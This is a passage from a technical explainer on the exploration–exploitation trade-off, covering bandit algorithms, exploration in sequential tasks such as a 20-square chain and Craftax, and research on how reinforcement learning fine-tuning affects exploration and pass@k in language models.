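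Reducing ε over time helps. Slivkins gives the schedule ε = (K ln t / t)^(1/3) for K options at round t. For the help desk, ε falls to 12 per cent by the 10,000th caller and 3 per cent by the millionth. The total loss from random choices is about 87 by the 10,000th caller and 2,200 by the millionth. But the method still explores without using earlier results. With ten replies, it would test a hopeless one as often as a close rival to the best, a flaw that *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) calls fundamental.

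**Upper confidence bound** methods give each option a bonus for being uncertain and pick the highest total. In UCB1, the best-known version, the score is

score(a) = average(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a))

where t is the number of rounds so far and n(a) is how often the agent has tried option a. An option can score highly because it has done well or because the agent has hardly tried it. The bonus shrinks with every trial and grows slowly while the agent neglects the option.

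Suppose the trials start as they did when the greedy desk got stuck, with A failing and B working. B then fails on its next trial and works on the one after.

| Rounds so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | B, which fails |
| 3 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.55 | B, which works |
| 4 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | A |

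After four rounds A has never worked and B has worked twice out of three times, yet the desk goes back to A.

Slivkins gives a short argument for why this limits regret. He uses a slightly larger bonus, with ln T in place of ln t, so that with high probability every average stays within its bonus of the true rate. A's score is then at least 0.6, and B's score is at most 0.5 plus twice its bonus. The desk sends B only when B's score is at least as high as A's, so B's bonus must be at least 0.05, which is possible only while n(B) is below 800 ln T. Up to about 7,400 of the first 10,000 callers could therefore get reply B, which is a weak guarantee, but only about 11,100 of a million could.

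UCB1 usually does much better than its guarantee. If we set the two scores equal and replace the averages with the true success rates, B gets about 880 of the first 10,000 callers, for a regret of roughly 90, and about 2,500 of the first million, for a regret of roughly 250.

**Thompson sampling**, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random draws to explore. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate. In every round it draws one rate at random from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw and updates that option's distribution with the result. If the agent starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after s successes and f failures the probability of a rate p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

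After the unlucky start, A's distribution is proportional to 1 − p and B's is proportional to p. A's draw is higher than B's with probability 1/6, so the desk may still send A. Suppose the draws are 0.28 for A and 0.71 for B. The desk sends B, which fails. B's distribution becomes proportional to p(1 − p), and the probability that A's next draw is higher rises to 3/10. Suppose the next draws are 0.46 for A and 0.39 for B. The desk sends A, which works. Each reply now has one success and one failure, so the desk is equally likely to send either.

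As results come in, the distributions narrow and the worse option is chosen less often. Exploration therefore decreases without a schedule, although the designer still has to choose the starting distributions.

### How regret grows

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how slowly regret can grow. It applies to any method that does reasonably well on every problem of a given kind. The condition excludes a desk that always sends A, which has no regret here but would do badly if B were the better reply. A method that has to cope with both cases must try B often enough to rule out a success rate above 0.6. The number of trials depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data from one distribution reveals that it didn't come from another. For success rates p and q, it is

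kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it equals 0.0204. In the long run the desk has to send B to at least ln T / 0.0204 callers, or about 49 ln T. Each adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the leading term of the bound is 4.9 ln T. That is 45 after 10,000 callers and 68 after a million.

| Method | Growth in this problem | Regret after 10,000 callers | Regret after a million |
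|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy after one trial each | T | at least 200 | at least 20,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant 10% (random choices only) | T | 50 | 5,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, shrinking ε (random choices only) | about T^(2/3) | 87 | 2,200 |
| Explore-then-commit, general rule for N | about T^(2/3) | 97 | 2,400 |
| UCB1 (rough estimate) | ln T | 90 | 250 |
| Leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound | ln T | 45 | 68 |

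Thompson sampling has no equally simple formula, but when rewards are 0 or 1, the ratio of its regret to the leading term approaches 1 as T grows.

The leading term is asymptotic, so it describes how regret grows when T is very large, and regret can be lower than this at any particular T. After 100 callers the term is 23, but a desk that sent B to all 100 would lose only 10. Explore-then-commit with N = 300 loses 36 over 10,000 callers, which is less than the leading term of 45 but doesn't contradict the theorem. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove that regret grows almost in proportion to T at first, because no reasonable method can yet tell the options apart. Growth becomes logarithmic only once the method has identified the best option with high confidence, and they warn that many applications may never reach that point, especially those with many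 options. When they simulated Thompson sampling on six options with success rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent, its regret stayed well below the leading term for as long as they could usefully run it.

A smaller gap makes the leading term larger, because the options are harder to tell apart, but each mistake loses less. For a given T, the hardest problems have a gap of around 1/√T. With 10,000 callers, that means success rates such as 0.50 and 0.51. A desk that always chose the worse option would then lose only 100 successes on average. UCB1 and Thompson sampling keep regret within the order of √(KT ln T) on every problem, and Garivier and colleagues give a short proof that no method can guarantee better than the order of √(KT).

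For a help desk with 10,000 callers, any of the exploring methods will do. A rule that gives a random reply to a fixed 10 per cent of callers is easy to build and loses no more reward than the alternatives. With a million callers, the same rule loses about twenty times as much reward as UCB1.

### When exploitation alone is enough

Exploration gives some people worse service so that later people can have better service (the section on actions tried on people discusses who should get the worse service). It also makes a system more complicated to build. Several results show that designers can sometimes do without exploration, if the cases that arrive are varied enough.

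*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies contextual bandits in which an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of the case's features, and each option has its own unknown weights. The greedy agent estimates the weights by least squares and picks the option with the highest predicted reward.

Variety among callers can replace exploration. Suppose callers have either a new device (x = +1) or an old one (x = −1), in equal numbers. Each reply's reward is its weight times x, plus noise. Reply A has a positive weight and reply B a negative one, so A suits new devices and B suits old ones. Suppose the desk's early estimates are the wrong way round, so it makes the wrong choice for every caller, sending A to old devices and B to new ones. Each reply still goes to half the callers, and a result from an old device is as informative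 about A's weight as one from a new device. The estimates therefore improve until the desk chooses correctly, even though it never sends a reply that it thinks is worse.

The general condition is called covariate diversity. Let X be the vector of a case's features. For every direction u, if we average XXᵀ over all cases, counting it as zero when X·u is negative, the smallest eigenvalue of the result must be at least λ₀, a fixed positive number. In other words, any plane through the origin splits the cases into two groups that each vary in every direction. The agent then gives each of two options at least a fixed share of the cases, whatever it currently believes, and those cases vary enough to estimate every weight. In the device example, λ₀ is ½.

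Under this condition, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret grows only with ln T, the best possible rate. The proof covers two options and assumes that cases arrive independently from one fixed distribution and that few of them fall close to the point where the options are equally good. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that under similar conditions, when performance is averaged over a prior distribution of problems, the greedy algorithm nearly matches the best rate of any algorithm on the same problem.

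Covariate diversity rules out a constant term in the reward, which is a severe restriction. A constant term lets one reply be better than the other by the same amount for everybody. If the desk's estimate of A's constant is far too low, it sends B to owners of both new and old devices and gets no more data on A. The original help desk is the extreme case, because its rewards are only constants. Without covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm may still find the best policy, and it is more likely to do so with little noise, few options, large gaps between them and plenty of initial data. But it can also get stuck, and its regret then grows in proportion to T.

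Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, study how much variety the greedy algorithm needs. They let an adversary choose the features of every case, then add a little random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each feature. If all options share one set of weights, greedy needs no initial data and its regret bound grows roughly as √T/σ². Every result then improves the predictions for every option, so the agent learns even about options it doesn't choose. Reducing the variety by cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by a hundred.

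If each option has its own weights, the greedy algorithm needs a "warm start" in which each option is tried several times. The number of trials needed depends on σ and the size of the weights but not on T. Kannan and colleagues show that without enough of these trials, regret on some simple problems grows in proportion to T with constant probability. So a designer whose options need separate models has to explore at first but can stop early.

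In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) prove exactly when greedy works in problems with a finite set of possible reward functions. It succeeds whenever learning the true average reward of any inferior option is enough to reveal that the option is inferior. Suppose the desk knew that the two success rates added up to 1.1. After learning that B works half the time, it could infer that A works 60 per cent of the time and switch. Without that knowledge, B's results fit equally well with a world in which A works only 40 per cent of the time and B is the right choice. Slivkins and colleagues call such a world a decoy. If one exists, greedy has some chance of settling on the wrong option for ever, though the chance may be very small.

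They also show that when no decoy exists, almost any sensible algorithm succeeds, so the greedy algorithm succeeds because the problem is easy. For bandits without features, greedy fails on almost all problems in the standard families they examine. With features, it can succeed if the cases are diverse and the reward has a simple parametric form, such as a weighted sum. If the reward is only assumed to vary smoothly with the features, greedy again fails on almost all problems.

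The greedy algorithm often looks better in experiments than in theory. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, in which greedy beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. The theorems treat any positive chance of permanent failure as failure, but an algorithm that rarely gets stuck can still do better on average over finite datasets because it uses no decisions for exploration.

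A designer who isn't sure whether the cases are diverse enough can use Greedy-First, also from Bastani and colleagues. It begins with pure exploitation and monitors how varied each option's cases have been. If the variety for any option grows too slowly, it switches to an algorithm that explores. This keeps regret on the order of ln T without requiring covariate diversity. But if one option is worse for everybody, a good policy gives it few cases, so Greedy-First always switches.

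### Information is worth more when more decisions remain

Suppose the desk knows that one reply works 60 per cent of the time and has just received a new reply, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The new reply works half the time on average, so trying it on the last caller instead of the known reply lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1.

With n callers left, the desk could try the new reply once, keep it if it works and drop it if it fails. After one success, the new reply's expected success rate rises to 2/3. The trial therefore has an even chance of raising the success rate for the remaining n − 1 callers from 0.6 to 0.667, an average gain of 0.033 per caller. The trial itself loses 0.1 on average, so the net benefit is 0.033 × (n − 1) − 0.1. This is a loss of 0.1 with one caller left, zero with four, and a gain of 0.07 with six.

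The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed in the 1970s, makes this kind of calculation exact for an agent that discounts future rewards. Each option gets a number that depends only on its own record, and the agent maximises its expected discounted return by always picking the option with the highest number. An option's index is the guaranteed reward per round that would make an agent indifferent between taking the guarantee for ever and trying the option first, with the right to switch to the guarantee at any time. For the new reply, the index is 0.5 when γ = 0, about 0.70 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.87 when γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.9 should therefore try the new reply even if its established one works 65 per cent of the time.

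The index reduces a problem with many options to a separate calculation for each, but only under strict assumptions. The agent must start with a correct prior distribution for every option, and results from one option must reveal nothing about another. It must use one option at a time, while the others stay unchanged. Rewards must lose value at a constant rate over an unlimited future. A fixed number of callers, a cost of switching or success rates that drift would break these assumptions. The index also maximises discounted return rather than minimising regret, so an agent with γ = 0.9 may permanently stop trying the better reply after a few failures, because the benefit of finding out would come too late to count for much.

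People explore more when they have more choices left. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined data from earlier studies in which 1,392 people played the Horizon Task. In each game, a player chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts differ by 4 to 30 points. The experimenter fixes the first four choices to control what the player knows about each machine. The player then gets either one free choice or six. The study compared the first free choice in the two kinds of game, when players had the same information and only the number of chances to use what they learned differed.

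They modelled the probability of choosing machine a over machine b as

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η))

where ΔR is the difference in average payout so far, ΔI shows which machine the player has seen less of, and B is a preference for the left or right side. The bonus α measures directed exploration, a deliberate preference for the less familiar machine, much as in UCB1. The noise η measures random exploration, because a larger η makes choices depend less on the payouts. Both were clearly higher when players had six choices left.

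The study mainly tested whether the extra noise is random or follows a pattern that the simple model misses. Neural networks fitted the choices better overall, but the difference between short and long games remained. When given the player's identity, they predicted 82 per cent of choices correctly in short games and 76 per cent in long ones. Luo and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the choices are random, since gaze, attention or boredom, which they didn't measure, might explain some of the variation. The results show that people adjust their exploration in the right direction, but not whether they adjust it by the right amount.

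Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek two bandit tasks that people had already done. In one, which had two options with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds, models that reasoned before answering showed about as much directed and random exploration as people did, while models that answered immediately showed less directed exploration. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The experiment also didn't compare long games with short ones, so it can't show whether the models explored more when they had more choices left.

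The other task had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. Reasoning also helped here, bringing the models' regret close to people's in some conditions, but the models' directed exploration remained less effective. People had lower regret overall than both the models and the standard bandit algorithms. Those algorithms explore less and less because they are designed for success rates that never change. When rates drift, an option that was worse a hundred rounds ago may now be the best, and the constant share of random choices that wastes 5,000 fixes at the help desk helps detect such changes.

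## Choosing how to explore when early actions decide what can be reached later

Exploration is harder when actions change later situations, because the agent may have to choose well many times in a row before it sees anything worth learning, and random choices rarely get it that far. A help desk choosing between two replies doesn't have this problem, because after sending one caller the worse reply, it can still send the next caller the better one.

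### Twenty correct choices in a row

In a chain of 20 squares, an agent chooses between two actions on each square. One action moves the agent to the next square, and the other ends the episode with no reward. The correct action on square 20 earns a reward of 1, and no other action earns a reward. The correct action differs from square to square, so no general habit helps.

An agent that acts at random gets the reward once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes on average. Epsilon-greedy does no better, because every estimate stays at zero until the first success and the agent breaks ties at random. It does worse if the wrong action on square 1 yields 0.01, because the agent learns to prefer that action and, with ε = 0.1, takes the correct one only 5 per cent of the time. It then reaches the reward about once in 10.5 million episodes.

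One success is not enough for Q-learning because, as in the three-square corridor, it gives value only to the last square. The agent has to reach square 19 by chance again, then square 18, and so on, which takes about another million episodes.

UCB1's bonus for rarely tried actions doesn't help if the agent applies it to each square separately, because the agent then tries both actions equally often on every square. Half its episodes get past square 1, a quarter get past square 2, and in its first 1,048,576 episodes it reaches square 20 only twice.

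### Planning a route to untried actions

R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, makes the agent plan how to reach actions it has not tried. The agent records what followed each action in each state. Until it has tried an action m times in a state, it assumes that taking the action there leads to the highest possible reward at every later step. It solves the Bellman equations for this optimistic model, follows the resulting policy and updates its records. Either the agent receives about as much reward as the model predicted, or it reaches and tries an action it has rarely tried, which improves the model.

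Nothing in the chain is random, so m = 1 is enough. An untried action on square 12 makes that square look valuable, and the Bellman equation passes this value back to square 1, so the agent heads for square 12 on purpose. Each failed episode permanently rules out one wrong action. Since there are 20 wrong actions, the agent gets the reward by the 21st episode at the latest. If outcomes were partly random and m were 50, it would need 2,000 tries to learn about all 40 actions.

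Other methods replace the fixed threshold with a confidence bonus. The agent adds an amount such as β/√n(s, a) to the reward for action a in state s, where n(s, a) counts its past tries and β sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus is part of the reward, it also raises the values of earlier states through the Bellman equation, shrinking by the discount factor γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on square 20 adds 0.135 to the value of square 1, but with γ = 0.5 it adds only 0.000002. An agent with a short horizon therefore has little reason to explore distant states.

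Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to whole models. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible Markov decision processes. Before each episode, it draws one of these processes, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy to the end. Suppose the agent knows that each square of the chain has one correct action, but not which. The model it draws contains a guess for every square. The agent follows these guesses until one fails, which reveals the correct action for that square. On average, half of its guesses are wrong, so it fails about ten times and gets the reward in about the 11th episode.

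Keeping to one model for a whole episode prevents dithering. An agent might start in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end, knowing that there is a reward at one end but not which one. If it drew a new model at every step, it would turn back and forth at random and need 100 steps on average to reach an end, compared with ten if it kept to its first draw.

Both approaches require a model that the agent can solve, which rules out most large problems. Developers can approximate both, for example by training several networks on different samples of the data and following one network per episode. Optimism can also be dangerous in the real world, because the agent will try harmful actions to find out what they do.

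### Bonuses for novelty

When there are too many states to count, developers often reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar ones. One common method trains a second network to predict what the agent will observe next and gives the agent a bonus proportional to the prediction error. As states become familiar, the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so the agent moves on.

Rewarding prediction error fails when something is unpredictable but useless. Suppose square 1 of the chain also has a coin that the agent can toss instead of moving. The best possible prediction is a 50 per cent chance of heads, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however long the network trains. Twenty tosses therefore earn a bonus of 5 per episode, while the reward at the end of the chain is only 1. The bonuses for new squares shrink as the agent learns, so the policy with the highest total reward, including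 bonuses, is to toss the coin for ever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a robot that stops in front of a television showing static. Counting visits to states has a similar weakness, since a clock in the corner of the screen makes every state look new.

Rewarding a fall in prediction error, rather than the error itself, removes the bonus for the coin, because the error in predicting it never falls. But improvement is harder to measure than error. Designers can also keep the bonus small. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define a bonus for language models that search a set of documents. A model gets 0.1 for retrieving a combination of documents that is new in the current batch, compared with 1 for a correct answer. It can't get more reward from novelty than from answering correctly, though the designer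 still has to choose the size of the bonus.

### Craftax and reachability

With enough experience, an agent can sometimes manage without these methods. Craftax is a survival game with 67 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or defeating a particular enemy. Each earns a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) first let an untrained network act more or less at random for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The network unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It placed a stone in about 1 per cent of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4 per cent.

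Cornelisse then trained a network from scratch for 20 billion steps with PPO, which explores by sampling from its own policy and keeps no count of visits. The small network had 14 million parameters and a memory for earlier observations. It earned 71 per cent of the maximum return, made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to level 6 of the dungeon, two levels short of the final boss.

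Cornelisse borrows the idea of reachability to explain how an agent gets from 14 achievements to many more. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) defines a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it during training. The end of our chain is therefore reachable, even though a random agent needs a million episodes to get there. Cornelisse asks a more practical question: how likely is the current policy to find something new by chance? That likelihood changes as the agent learns. A random player rarely has the wood for a table and a pickaxe, but a player that has learned to collect wood often does, and with a pickaxe it can mine stone.

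The chain shows how much this matters. Suppose every correct choice earned a small reward, and the agent reliably repeated rewarded choices but remembered nothing about wrong ones. It would fail once per square on average and finish the chain in about 21 episodes, even with random exploration. (The section on rewarding each step discusses the risks of adding such rewards.)

Longer training gives rare events more chances to happen. Twenty billion steps make 2 million episodes of 10,000 steps, so an event that happens by chance once in 100,000 episodes would still occur about 20 times. Such runs need a fast simulator. *Craftax*, the paper that introduced the game, reports that a billion steps of PPO on a simpler version of the game take less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Cornelisse's result is good evidence for simple exploration when the simulator is this fast and each achievement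 leads to the next, but not when there is a single distant reward. In 2 million episodes, random exploration would reach the end of a 20-square chain about twice and would almost certainly never reach the end of a 40-square chain.

### How language models explore

Each action of a language model adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the chosen token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. In practice, a language model explores by sampling several answers to the same question.

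A setting called the temperature controls how varied the samples are. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 2, and 0.975 and 0.025 at 0.6.

Most of the studies below use GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares answers to the same question. The model samples a group of answers, often eight, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. Each answer then gets an advantage:

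advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. Training makes every token in the correct answer more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, only 0.8 per cent of its groups of eight will contain a correct answer.

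### Entropy collapse

During training, a model's answers usually become more alike. Researchers track this with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A rapid fall in entropy, called entropy collapse, leaves later training with little variety to learn from.

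Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out how rewarding one token changes entropy. If training raises the score of a token with probability p by a small amount ε, entropy changes by about

ΔH = −ε p (H + ln p)

Rewarding a token therefore lowers entropy if p is above e^(−H) and raises it if p is below, while penalising a token has the opposite effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.80, so the threshold is 0.45. Raising the first token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.031, while raising the third token's score by the same amount increases entropy by 0.015.

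A full GRPO update also changes the scores of the other tokens, so the fixed threshold becomes an average over the model's choices. If rewards were unrelated to how likely each token was, the effects on entropy would cancel out to a first approximation. Entropy collapses because correct answers tend to consist of tokens that were already likely. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore leave out the tokens in each batch that have unusually large effects on entropy. This kept entropy more stable in their experiments.

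### Success in at least one of k tries

Average accuracy can rise while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. To detect this, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice they draw n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

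where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A but removes its slim chance of solving problem B.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

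The trained model is better for a user who reads only one answer, but a user with a proof checker and a large computing budget should prefer the starting model.

### Does training find solutions the starting model could not reach?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models when they compared language models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and problems involving images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

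| Training steps | pass@1 on test problems | pass@256 on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The starting model solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model find its existing solutions more often but had not taught it new ones. They suggest that pre-training helps exploration by making sensible answers likely enough to sample, but also limits it, because answers very different from those the pre-trained model tends to produce are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

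They tested two other explanations. A model given many attempts might guess the right number, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the starting model over many attempts, so low entropy explains only part of the loss.

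A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite in their paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a model for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. The training penalised the model for departing from a fixed copy, called the reference model, but they periodically reset this copy, which let the model move further from its starting point. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) explains that their clearest gains beyond the starting model were on puzzles where that model did poorly, such as two-dimensional shapes made from letters.

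The two sides had tested different amounts of training. The 450 steps by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 sampled answers. According to *BroRL* (2025), just extending a ProRL run by 535 steps took 10.4 million. That extension also showed a limit to longer training. The mathematics score was 62.1 after 225 extra steps and 62.0 after 535, while the puzzle score fell from 62.1 to 61.5. Raising the number of answers per question from 16 to 512 then improved scores in mathematics, programming and puzzles, in less time. If a model answers a question correctly 1 time in 500, a group of 16 answers has a 3 per cent chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 512 has a 64 per cent chance.

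*RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in one family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all. Yue and colleagues had left open whether larger-scale training might eventually surpass the starting model, so results like this limit how far their conclusion applies but don't contradict their measurements.

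### The evidence of 2026

Shorter training runs still mostly increase the frequency of solutions the model could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5 per cent. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, a difference that can easily be due to chance. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result, although they had not tried ProRL's recipe.

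A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. The researchers attribute these losses to overtraining. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate of 1/8 already gives a pass@256 of 1 when rounded to 14 decimal places. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it keeps making the model's answers more alike.

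Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests. Such training can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail all 256 attempts with probability 0.77.

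Signs of new ability are more common in tasks that require several dependent steps. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions by searching documents, and gave it 64 attempts with up to five searches each. Some questions required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the starting model never solved, and failed one that the starting model had solved. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved three new ones and failed seven that the starting model had solved.

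The five gains are weak evidence on their own, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time if training had no effect. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the model gained three and lost three, so some changes in each direction are to be expected. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

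In most of this research, nobody knows exactly what data the language model was pre-trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which certain strings can be replaced by single letters. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". After the model had learned single replacements, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter. They limited the length of its answers so that it couldn't solve the hardest problems one replacement at a time.

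On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. Because every valid step was known, it was possible to check how, and the model had learned to combine replacements, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, which suggests that shorter runs could miss them. They also did not develop reliably when the model had seen replacements mostly in isolation during pre-training, instead of one after another.

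A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Before training, the model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

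The two sides of the dispute can both be right, because training can build new solutions out of old steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, as in the chain, so it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the solution 12 per cent of the time, even though it never produced a full solution during training. Training only made existing steps more likely, but that was enough to bring the whole solution within reach. This works only if the easier problems use the same steps, and the experiments so far cover mostly small models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

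### Rewarding rare correct solutions

Several methods try to keep a model's answers varied. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more weight to correct solutions that use an unusual approach. They argue that entropy is a poor measure of variety, because two answers can use different words for the same method. For example, a model could solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with the quadratic formula and word the solution in many ways, but factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different approach.

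For each problem, the model samples eight solutions and a checker marks them. A larger model from the same family then reads all eight and groups them by their main idea, ignoring differences in notation or length. If f is the number of solutions in a group, each solution in it gets

weighted advantage = (1 / f^α) × (GRPO advantage)

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

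Suppose five solutions correctly use the quadratic formula, one correctly factors the equation and two are wrong, each in a different way. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every correct solution has an ordinary advantage of 0.58. With α = 1, the factoring solution keeps its advantage of 0.58, while each formula solution's advantage falls to 0.12. The factoring solution now has as much influence as the five formula solutions combined. Being unusual does not help the wrong solutions, which each keep an advantage of −1.73.

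The formula has two side effects. A mistake that many solutions share gets a smaller penalty per solution than an unusual one. The weighted advantages also no longer sum to zero (in this example they sum to −2.3), which can make training noisier. Hu and colleagues suggest rescaling the weights within each problem if this causes trouble.

They measured the results by averaging pass@k over all values of k from 1 to 256. These are the figures for a model with 7 billion parameters:

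| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Extra weight for rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Very hard mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Ordinary training lowered the score on three of the four tests. The new method scored higher than ordinary training on all four, but it only matched the untrained model on the very hard mathematics problems. With a stronger starting model, it led other methods designed to preserve variety by at most about 0.01. It also requires a judge that can recognise when two solutions share an idea, and running that judge on every group takes extra computation.

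Another option is to train directly for success in at least one of K attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's advantage as the average best reward in groups of K answers that include it, minus the average in groups that exclude it. With eight answers and K = 4, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 1. Once five of the eight are correct, every group of four contains a correct answer, so all the advantages are zero and the model stops learning from that problem. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this method raised average pass@256 by 5.2 per cent over an earlier method with the same goal.

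Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, adapt optimism instead, by favouring reward estimates under which untried answers might turn out well. Accuracy improved by 1.0 to 1.3 per cent over the best alternatives. This gain is much smaller than the one optimism brings in the chain, perhaps because a pre-trained model is already more likely to produce answers worth trying.

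### Signs of too little and too much exploration

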